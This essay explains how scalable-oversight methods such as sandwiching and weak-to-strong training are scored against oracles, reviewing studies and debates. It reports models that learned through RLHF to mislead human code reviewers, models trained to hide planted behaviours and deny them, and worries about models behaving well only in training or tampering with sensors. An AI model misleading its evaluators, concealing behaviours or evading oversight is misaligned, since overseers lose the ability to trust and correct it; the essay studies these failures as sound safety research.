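# Evaluating oversight methods by comparison to an oracle available only in test domains

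## Testing oversight where the right answers are known

An oversight method is a procedure in which a person or a model judges an AI system's work, or trains the system on such judgements. The simplest method is to label the system's outputs. In other methods, a second model critiques the outputs, or two models debate an answer in front of a judge. To test a method, researchers use it on tasks whose right answers they already have, hide those answers from the supervisor, and then compare the results with them. The source of the answers is called the oracle. It can be a group of experts, an answer key, a program test, or anything else researchers trust enough to score the method with.

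*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a task with no oracle. An AI assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code, and people must decide whether the program does what the user wanted and whether it is safe to run. They cannot read and understand all of it, so they might open a few files, run the program on a few inputs and ask the assistant to explain the rest. If they approved it, their approval would look the same whether the program was sound or had a fault in a file nobody opened. Reviewing a second program the same way would not show them how reliable the routine is. To learn how often their approvals are right, they would need a list of correct verdicts, which would make the review unnecessary.

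Some of this is already happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, and names human review as the likely next bottleneck. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They expect human reviewers to be overwhelmed by the volume of output well before any single piece is too hard for an expert. *The End of Code Review* (2026) claims that reviewers approve agent-written code without properly checking it, because it looks right and the tests pass. This claim supports the position paper's own proposal to hand review to other agents. But giving reviewers more time does not seem to fully solve the problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*,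 McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid reviewers to criticise model-written code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They still caught far fewer of the known bugs than language models did, partly because they often lacked knowledge of the particular software library.

### Training on human judgement

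Unreliable judging matters more when developers use it to train the system. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. In the simplest version, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. But for many tasks people can recognise a good answer faster than they can produce one, so developers instead have them rate several of the model's outputs for the same request. Training needs far more scores than people could supply, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

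Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward. The oracle reward reflects what the developers truly want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the rating a person gives the output in limited time. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training raises the proxy reward, and developers hope that the other two rise with it. If the people cannot tell good work from bad, some bad outputs get high ratings, the reward model learns to score such outputs highly, and training then produces more of them. More training of the same kind makes this worse, because the errors do not average out as random mistakes would.

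Wen and colleagues measured the effect on programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. After the model was trained with RLHF, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, while the share that were correct barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before and 47.9% after. The trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students thought of. Wen and colleagues could see this only because each problem came with an oracle, a set of tests (about 34 on average) that the students never saw. Without those tests, a developer would have seen approval rise and concluded that training had worked.

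A fair objection to the programming result is that the reward came close to building in the students' weakness. The researchers lacked enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how the students checked code in a pilot study. However, the pattern held for questions about long texts, where the reward model had learned from a large public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. There the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When the researchers trained on the oracle reward itself, correctness did improve and the model misled people far less often, so the problem was the feedback rather than the training algorithm.

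*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues recall an older definition, from 2016, which concerned making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Supervisors' lack of ability is the harder problem, because money can in principle buy more of reviewers' time but cannot make up for skills they lack. Critique and debate are attempts to solve it, as is weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable one's labels in the hope that it will do better than its teacher. Somebody has to establish that each of these methods works.

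### The design in five steps

The experiments differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same plan or a shortened form of it.

1. Researchers choose a test domain, a set of tasks for which an oracle exists and on which the supervisor, working alone, does poorly.
2. They hide the oracle from the supervisor. Human participants may not ask the experts anything or read what experts have written on the subject.
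3. The supervisor applies the oversight method, either to decide which outputs are right or to train a model.
4. The researchers bring the oracle back and score the result with it.
5. They train another copy of the same model directly on the oracle's labels, score it in the same way, and compare.

Bowman and colleagues used human supervisors in a design called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who check the results. Burns and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor instead. They fine-tuned this weak supervisor on true labels, so that it knew the task about as well as its size allowed, and then had it label new examples. A much larger model, the strong student, learned from those labels alone, including the mistaken ones. They trained a second copy of the large model on the true labels, and its score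 was the strong ceiling. The usual summary of such an experiment is performance gap recovered, the fraction of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong ceiling that the student closed.

Steps four and five use the oracle for different purposes, and an experiment can include one without the other. Suppose a method produces a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. If the same model reaches 82% when it learns from the oracle, the supervision lost almost nothing, and most of the remaining errors come from the model's own limits. If it reaches 98%, the supervision held the model back. The 80% figure alone cannot distinguish these cases. Bowman and colleagues accepted this limitation in their first experiment, which used an existing answer key in place of experts. They note that without experts they could not easily measure the best performance an expert would have got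 out of the model.

The two jobs also require different amounts of data. Scoring takes a few hundred verdicts, which a handful of specialists can give in some weeks, while training a ceiling model can take many thousands. Mistakes in the oracle also affect the two jobs differently. If an answer key is wrong on 5% of its questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that has learned the key's systematic errors can score higher. The ceiling model is the most likely to learn those errors because its training labels come from the same source as the key, so it may outscore a model that is always correct.

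### What serves as an oracle

Expert judgement is the most natural candidate for an oracle, but it is surprisingly inconsistent. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 code changes written by AI. As a check, METR also had them review 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Some of the shortfall comes from the set-up, since the old code could not run through the projects' usual automatic checks. Some of it reflects taste, as the maintainers rated the average human change as 90% of the way to acceptable. METR adjusted for the shortfall by dividing every score by 68%, so a model with a raw acceptance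 rate of 34% gets 50%. This corrects the average but does not make individual verdicts more reliable.

An answer key removes the wavering, at least on the surface. Multiple-choice exams, the standard material, contain more faults than their wide use suggests. When Bowman and colleagues gave people questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions previously used to test models, they found recurring formatting errors that the maintainers had to fix. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 319 items built on medical exam questions and passed only 222 as unambiguous and ready to use. Those questions had been selected adversarially, which probably explains some of the rejections, because a search for questions that models get wrong will also find bad questions. Who wrote the key also matters. For one code benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*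 (2026), people labelled 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated against people labelled the other 39. Elsewhere in the same work, the software that loaded the human labels had flipped some of them.

Even a key with no errors is also limited because it covers only the verdict, not the reason for it. A judge who rejects a flawed proof by objecting to a valid step still gets full marks. Recchia and colleagues therefore recorded either the location or the nature of the error in each flawed solution. They also collected arguments that correctly call a program faulty but identify the wrong fault. A method that produces many correct verdicts for wrong reasons is likely to fail on harder problems, and an ordinary key can't be used to detect this.

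Program tests are fast and inexpensive, and they give the same answer every time, but they can reject working code and accept faulty code. OpenAI audited about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, selecting problems that models often failed to solve. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. The share would be lower for the whole benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks there at about 30%. Some of those tests require details that the task never mentions, and others check so little that an unfinished repair passes. Even good tests can leave out much of what a user wants from code. METR found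 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, after correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

Researchers can also create an oracle by withholding a text. QuALITY is a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with an answer key based on the responses of several readers who had no time limit. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes, too little for most people to read the story, so they had to rely on a model that had the full text. This approach needs no specialists, and the answer key is highly reliable. But withholding the text does not always work. One of the five participants answered 89% of the questions correctly without any help, against 49% for the others, and the researchers excluded that person from the results. A more serious problem is that these judges lack access to the text,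 so a well-chosen quotation can be enough to answer the question, whereas someone facing a million lines of code can open any file and still not understand it. McAleese and colleagues call the unread story a "toy setting", invaluable for early research, and argue that methods must now be shown to work on more realistic tasks.

Later events can sometimes serve as the oracle. Anthropic had its automated code reviewer check old changes to its codebase, then compared the problems it flagged with the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot service. The reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs in time. Nobody knew the answers when the code went in, which makes this a fairer test than most. But the incident list includes only bugs that did visible damage, so it omits those nobody has noticed yet and can't be used to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Anthropic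 also used later events to judge research decisions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, asked models for a better next step, and had another model, which could see how the session ended, choose between the researcher's step and the proposed one. The record shows the result of the researcher's step, but nobody tried the proposed step, so the judging model had to guess its result.

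The last kind is a fact that the experimenter has planted. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working code and record what they had done, so that it was known for certain what was wrong with the code. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did something similar with whole models. They trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to some country, and to deny it when asked, then sent an investigating agent to find out what it was. Planting the fact makes the answer certain but the test less realistic. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs do not follow the natural distribution of a model's errors. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing it were easier to expose than those trained on example conversations,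 and the agent's best tools lost much of their advantage on the latter.

Planting a rule can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models with a planted decision rule and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation and that their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler technique, one common tool for reading a model's internal activity improved most on the models that had regained most of their general ability. A method's score against planted facts therefore depends partly on how the facts were planted. The most worrying evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who tested a detection technique that had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs written by a model with a planted flaw. On their own model, which had learned to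 mislead people without anyone intending it, the technique did little better than guessing.

### Correctness, preference and honesty

Oracles differ in what they measure. Program tests and exam keys measure correctness, within the range of what they check. A maintainer's decision mixes correctness with preference, since a change can work and still be rejected for its style. In one of the three settings that Burns and colleagues studied, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. A student that matches the "true" labels there has learned what people like, which the experiments of Wen and colleagues show may be a wrong answer that is well argued. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reference labels. Direct measurement or one careful reader can establish whether a tool call succeeded, but a subjective feature needs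 several raters, who will often disagree. Averaging their answers gives a steadier estimate of what such raters think, but not of any fact beyond their opinions.

An answer key cannot measure honesty, which Burns and colleagues use to mean a model reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. A model may give a false answer by honest mistake, or give a correct answer it has no confidence in, in order to please. To score honesty, a researcher has to know what the model believes, and planted facts are the closest available substitute for that knowledge. When an AuditBench model denies the behaviour it was trained to have, Sheshadri and colleagues know the denial is false. They infer that the model knows this too, because many of the models readily admitted their behaviour before they were trained not to confess.

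Some questions have no possible oracle. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and must choose between the patient who arrived first and the patient who is likely to live longer. Part of this decision has an oracle, because a doctor's forecasts of survival can be compared with how long patients actually live. But there is no oracle for whether survival should decide the matter. A panel of medical ethicists could vote, but the result would only record the panel's opinions, and people who disagree about the ventilator will tend to disagree about whom to put on the panel. Even someone convinced that the question has a true answer has no source for it that the other side would accept. Researchers do use moral questions in these experiments. The 22 language datasets of Burns and colleagues include some on ethics, each reduced to a choice between two labels. A student model that recovers those labels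 has recovered the judgments of whoever supplied them. That may be enough for easy cases, where nearly everyone agrees, but on contested ones a high score is compatible with a mistaken moral view.

All of these scores come from test domains. No oracle exists in the target domain, which consists of the tasks people want the methods for. Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, there will be no true labels to train a ceiling on. There is no record of use to consult instead, since Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. Bowman and colleagues concede that on present systems the techniques are "often both unnecessary and cumbersome". Where a good oracle exists, a developer can train on it directly and does not need the method, though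 it might still save the cost of experts. With the million-line program, steps four and five of the design cannot be carried out, so a reviewer has only the method and its results from test domains.

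## Sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise and experts check

The practice of scoring non-experts' supervision against experts goes back to a proposal by Cotra (2021), *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. At the time, no language model could outperform the best human specialists at giving advice or writing code, but Cotra pointed out that some models could already outperform particular groups of people. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was trained on a great deal of text about illness, so it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it did not, because it had learned to continue text plausibly, and when someone described their symptoms, a plausible continuation was often what a stranger on Reddit would write.

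Cotra, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, called a model narrowly superhuman if it has the potential to beat some large group of people at a particular task, even though other people can still beat it. The task also had to be "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can write down a rule that scores it. Go does not qualify because its rules settle who won. The developers of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, therefore never needed a person's judgement to train it.

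In the sandwiching experiment Cotra proposed, experts first train the model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which shows what it can do. Researchers then look for a procedure that lets non-experts train it to the same standard. Cotra suggested having people who cannot program supervise a coding model, or having people who speak only one language supervise a translation model, perhaps with a dictionary. The non-experts could get help from other models, split the problem among many people, or ask the model to explain itself in simpler terms. But the procedure could not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, because a method specific to French would not carry over to physics.

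The main argument for sandwiching was that it gives people practice for eventually supervising models that are better than all of them at nearly everything. The closest exercise available was supervising a model that is better than some people at one thing. Cotra expected this to settle many practical details, such as which judges to hire and how to combine their verdicts. She also thought it safer to meet serious failures early, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. Most boldly, she saw no particular reason for the tools to fail once a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, if the same tools had already let people of several ability levels match experts in several subjects. That is a small step, and the argument gives little reason to expect the tools to work on models far more capable than the best humans.

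The nearest precedent she knew of was a 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, in which a model trained on human ratings wrote better summaries than the posters had. The raters could tell a good summary from a bad one, so the project did not test whether people can supervise work they cannot judge themselves.

### What a sound project needs

Researchers who took up the proposal soon wrote that a project needs an aligned metric (another name for the oracle) and a model that can outperform the people who label its training data.

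A project also needs a task where ordinary training on the labellers' feedback falls well short of what is possible. The shortfall should arise because the feedback rewards the wrong thing, not because the model is too weak. The clearest sign of this would be that a larger model trained in the same way does no better. Finally, researchers need a method, preferably a simple one, that they expect to beat ordinary training.

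Suppose a model answers questions about scientific papers and has the full text of each paper, while the people who label its answers see only the abstract. The metric is easy to obtain, because other people can read the whole paper and judge the answers. The model can also outperform its labellers, since it has text that they lack. A more detailed version of this project gave labellers snippets of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) from a long document. Its proposer rated it five out of five for the metric but only two for headroom. A model trained on documents short enough for the labellers to read in full might already do well on long ones, which would leave little room for a better method to improve the results. Suitable questions were also hard to choose, because supervision is too easy when a single passage contains the answer, and the models of 2021 might not manage questions that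 require piecing together many passages.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research design with an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get good performance out of a model, revising their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts examine the model only after the non-experts stop, and compare it with one trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers change the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can tell whether any method of that type works and how badly it fails when it does not. The goal is a method that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, because no expert will be available to correct them in the target domain.

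Bowman and colleagues ran a much simpler experiment that left out the central step of Cotra's proposal, which was training the model. Participants chatted with a finished assistant and then gave their own answers, which the experiment scored. Bowman and colleagues argue that success in this setup is nearly as good as success in the full design, since reliable answers could later serve as training data. But training can also make a model harder to judge, as RLHF did in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Bowman and colleagues' assistant had also been through RLHF, but on other people's ratings, so the participants never faced a model that had learned from their own mistakes.

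The questions came from MMLU and from QuALITY, with its five-minute limit. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation at any time. Restarting cleared the assistant's context, but the participants could still see the earlier transcript. They saw the correct answer after each question.

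The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people leave out one participant in each group.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
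| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person using the model thus outscored both a person alone and the model alone by about ten points or more. The participants' notes give some idea of how. On MMLU, they came to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not bias them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then looked for them in the story.

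However, the model had little advantage over the non-experts on MMLU. Asked directly, it did no better than one unaided person, and four unaided people voting together matched its best score. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants with the model's help were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly when the conversation went beyond one turn. They suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them. Lower accuracy in longer conversations does not prove this, since people probably talk longer about harder questions.

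A rough calculation shows how much the rule could achieve. If a person either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses at random, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If they keep those answers and take the model's for everything else, and the model is right 57.2% of the time there too, they will score about 76%. Participants actually scored 75.4%. That last assumption is generous, because questions that people cannot answer are probably harder for the model as well. Still, participants could have reached the MMLU result with hardly any skill at judging the model's claims. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, and participants scored 76.8%, so checking quotations probably did help them. The rule also stops being useful once the model knows everything that the person knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

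Bowman and colleagues do not think their results justify relying on plain conversation to oversee more capable models, and they give six reasons. Two concern the simplified design, in which the questions were unambiguous and multiple-choice and nobody trained the model on what the participants had learned. The questions also resembled material that is common on the web, so the model had already had a kind of supervised training for them. Conversation reveals only what the model will state when asked, and the model may have other relevant information. The results are also limited by the exclusion of participants such as the person left out of the MMLU group, who had scored 84% alone, against 57% for the rest. Without such people in the data, it is harder to notice cases where the model's help adds nothing.

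The remaining two reasons concern knowing when to stop. In the full design, non-experts must decide for themselves when their method is good enough, but these participants could check their results against the correct answers. They would probably have needed those answers, because their confidence was not a reliable guide to when to stop. Access to the model raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, but on the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

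### Objections and replies

As soon as Cotra's proposal appeared, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized it in detail. He argued that people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes, so training on their feedback produces systems that look good to the supervisors without being good. He expected any project that measured its success by human feedback alone to fail, but also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their systems would be trained to look good. Later results from Wen and colleagues support his first point, since after RLHF their judges were more often completely confident that a wrong answer was right.

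Sandwiching was the part of the proposal Wentworth liked, because experts can catch work that only looks good. Even so, he thought there was an 80% chance that no solution could carry over between subjects without major conceptual progress. He also predicted that many readers would overlook the condition that makes the problem hard, which is that training may not use any data from the experts. Cotra agreed and said the post should have stressed this more.

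Cotra and Wentworth disagreed about how hard the problem was. Cotra thought that too few people had tried for anyone to know. Wentworth answered that people had been trying for centuries, and gave contracts as an example. A business owner knows what the deal is for and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. One reply was that an owner with a year to study the law would do much better, and that although this is impractical for people, many copies of an AI system might supply the equivalent amount of thought. Another was that a solution is often much easier to check than to find. The commenter who made this point said that a competent physicist would catch a false recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, but was less confident about biology and social problems. The contract example is also weaker than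 it looks, because owners and lawyers have rarely been able to do what sandwiching is supposed to allow, which is to try many ways of working together and score each one against an expert's contract.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) sets up almost the same situation for software. A user knows roughly what they want but cannot fully specify it or check the result, and an expert who did not help produce the work scores how closely it matches the user's intent. The expert needs a statement of that intent complete enough to score against, which the user cannot supply outside an experiment.

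Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's post. Yudkowsky mainly objected that the proposal treats the model as a black box. GPT-3 contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for work that studied the model's internals than for new ways of influencing its behavior from outside. But he thought sandwiching could help researchers test whether a method keeps a model from fooling people, if the supervisors are easy to fool and the checkers are hard to fool. This works only while the model is too weak to fool the checkers, and only if the researchers don't make too many attempts.

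Yudkowsky was more worried about what people would conclude from a success. A method might work in an experiment because the model could not yet reason in detail about human psychology, the training had applied only a little pressure, or the test inputs resembled the training inputs. Each of these conditions could fail with a much more capable system. He wanted researchers to list such conditions alongside their results, which Bowman and colleagues partly did by listing six limits. Despite these worries, he agreed with Cotra's description of his position as "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of most other work on alignment.

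Hubinger feared that researchers trying to make a model useful at some task would spend most of their time on task-specific engineering and learn little about alignment. He would have preferred to tell people to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that this would attract work on errors people can easily spot, whereas the interesting problem starts when the model is better than its supervisors at something. Hubinger had not considered this and thought it was a good point, but he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

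Another objection was that experts and non-experts may hold different values. One commenter imagined non-experts who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support a right to it. Neither group need be mistaken, but the design would count every disagreement as a failure by the non-experts. Wentworth thought this mattered little for safety. He thought the values that determine whether an AI system causes a disaster are so obvious that people forget to state them, such as not wanting a fusion power plant design that somebody could easily turn into a bomb. If he is right, sandwiching is still useful for most of what matters, but an experimenter has to keep contested questions out of the test set.

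Cotra herself had raised the most serious worry, that a capable model might behave well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, and cause harm later. She conceded that her suggested projects were not designed to reveal this, but she thought that smaller instances of such deception would probably appear first, and that researchers already working with large models would be well placed to study them. She later published an essay on how naive safety efforts could end in an AI takeover. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, she said she was still fairly optimistic about it. In her view, carefully built versions of debate and related methods, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, could make a significant difference, and sandwiching was a way to test them.

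### Whether the human adds anything

Later experiments with more participants have made the result of Bowman and colleagues look less general. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and chose topics that hardly any of them would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

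With the model's help, participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up right in 72 of these. In 40 of the 72 they succeeded by probing, for example by getting the model to contradict itself, and in another 20 the model had changed its answer during the conversation. But since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have ended up wrong in roughly 100 cases where the model's direct answer was right. They could find some of the model's errors, but they couldn't distinguish them from its correct answers well enough to do better than accepting every answer.

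Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. Reading them made no clear difference to overall accuracy, though these participants did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Those questions matter more for oversight, but the comparison was exploratory. These participants were also worse at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

One obvious explanation is that people recruited online spent a median of only seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. The second study removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 supplied an answer with its reasoning, again right 75% of the time, and half the participants also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested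 checking. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so after about sixteen hours of research each, neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This is consistent with confirmation bias, since people who have already read an answer tend to notice the evidence for it.

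*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that fact-checking was more accurate when people judged only the sentences a model was unsure about. The Google DeepMind team built a model that checks whether a sentence written by an AI system is factually accurate, and tested it on 1,918 sentences that careful human raters had already labelled. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online. On the 280 sentences where the model's stated confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's vote for these 280 sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

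They then tried nine ways of showing people the checker's work on the difficult sentences. Most did not help. When people saw the model's verdict and reasoning, they did much better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Only one way clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%, by showing the search results and the quotations that the model had selected, without its opinion. With this help and a majority vote, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%.

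The benefit did not last. By a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and individuals working alone scored 82.7% on the whole set. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. A sandwiching experiment with beginners can therefore show a gain that would disappear among people who oversee models professionally.

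The two sets of results are consistent once we account for whether people or the model were better at the questions. In the law and language questions, the model was far ahead of the participants, and their attempts to correct it did more harm than good. In the fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues had identified the sentences on which people did better than the model. A review of 106 earlier experiments, cited by both groups, found the same pattern: human-AI pairs tended to beat the AI alone when the human was stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This counts against simple forms of assistance, because the model will usually be stronger in the target domain. Better methods may still work, since Recchia and colleagues tested only very simple ones. They present the 75% achieved by simply deferring to the model as a baseline that any proposed method ought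 to beat.

None of these studies trained a model on the non-experts' verdicts either. Recchia and colleagues came closest by showing GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and telling it to imitate that person's way of questioning when answering new questions. One participant's example raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but none raised it by ten points. That participant's conversations were unusually long, and they seem to have helped by giving the model more chances to reconsider. A model that was consistently wrong or trying to deceive would not have corrected itself this way.

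### Experts who share the non-experts' mistake

These designs all assume that the experts are right. Bowman and colleagues define experts as people who make a good-faith effort and have all the skills and knowledge needed to oversee the task. Good faith is fairly easy to arrange, but experts can lack knowledge without realizing it.

A bacterium causes a large share of stomach ulcers, but until the 1980s most doctors and most of their patients blamed stress and excess acid. Suppose researchers had run a sandwiching experiment in 1980, with lay people supervising, doctors checking, and a model that had worked out the true cause from scattered laboratory reports. The lay people ask what causes ulcers, and the model names a bacterium. This sounds wrong to them, so they mark the answer down, and after training the model says "stress". The doctors score that answer as correct, so the experiment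 counts as a success even though the supervision removed a piece of knowledge from the model.

Errors that experts share with non-experts can even reverse the ranking of two oversight methods. Suppose a model knows the true answers to 100 medical questions, while doctors and lay people share a false belief about ten of them and the doctors are right about the other 90. A method that gets the model to report everything it knows will score 90, because the doctors will mark ten true answers as wrong. A worse method, which gets the model to repeat its supervisors' opinion wherever they hold a firm one and report what it knows elsewhere, will score 100. Comparison with a model trained by the doctors does not help, because that model has learned the same ten errors and also scores 100.

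Expert errors do more damage when non-experts share them, because the two groups then agree and nobody has a reason to investigate. Careless slips by doctors lower every method's score by about the same amount. If doctors hold a false belief that lay people do not share, the two groups disagree, and somebody may look into the reason. The fact-checking experiment could contain shared errors. Its reference labels came from careful human raters, who presumably relied on published sources just as the participants did, so both groups may have accepted falsehoods that are widespread online.

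For models that outperform every human expert, Cotra suggested giving both experts and non-experts the best available AI assistance and checking whether the two groups train similar models. This could uncover a mistake the groups share if the assistants don't make it too. But if both groups use the same assistants, they will also share any new mistakes the assistants introduce, and their agreement would again be mistaken for success.

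Cotra also suggested using hindsight. Researchers can train one model to pick shares using analysts' opinions and compare it with another trained on how the shares performed over the following year. Outcomes can expose mistakes that analysts and amateurs share. Hindsight would also have settled the ulcer question, since antibiotics cured patients when advice about stress had not. But it is slow and works only if somebody tries the unpopular answer. Cotra did not want to rely on it for long, because a strongly superhuman system might be able to tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to find out what happened.

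## How performance gap recovered is computed and misread

Performance gap recovered (PGR) places the strong student's score on a scale that runs from the weak supervisor's score to the strong ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Each of the three scores comes from its own training run. Burns and colleagues trained the weak supervisor and the ceiling model on true labels and the student on the supervisor's labels, then gave all three the same test. If the weak supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%.

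A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had learned from the oracle, and 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student would get 0 if it imitated its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included.

Dividing by the gap lets us compare tasks with very different scores, but it discards the scores themselves. If the weak supervisor, student and ceiling score 60%, 90% and 100% on one task, and 60%, 63% and 64% on another, PGR is 0.75 on both, but the student is wrong on 10% of cases in the first task and 37% in the second. Perfect labels could remove all of the student's errors on the first task, but would raise its score by only one point on the second.

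A more accurate student can even get a lower PGR. Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, which was right 56.6% of the time, to supervise two newer models. One student reached 60.7% under a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The other reached 64.2%, above the first student's ceiling, and is the better classifier to rely on, but its PGR was only 42% because its own ceiling was 74.9%.

### What the ceiling stands for

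Suppose in the 60-70-80 example the researchers stop training the ceiling model too early and it reaches only 75%. The student has not changed, but its PGR rises from 0.5 to 10/15, or 0.67. This mistake is easy to make because researchers naturally spend more effort tuning their own method than tuning the model they compare it with.

The training method matters as much as the amount of training. When Burns and colleagues left large models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their internal activity, using true labels, accuracy averaged 72%. When they fine-tuned the whole model on true labels, it averaged 82%. If a supervisor scored 60% and its student 70%, PGR would be 0.83 with the first ceiling and 0.45 with the second.

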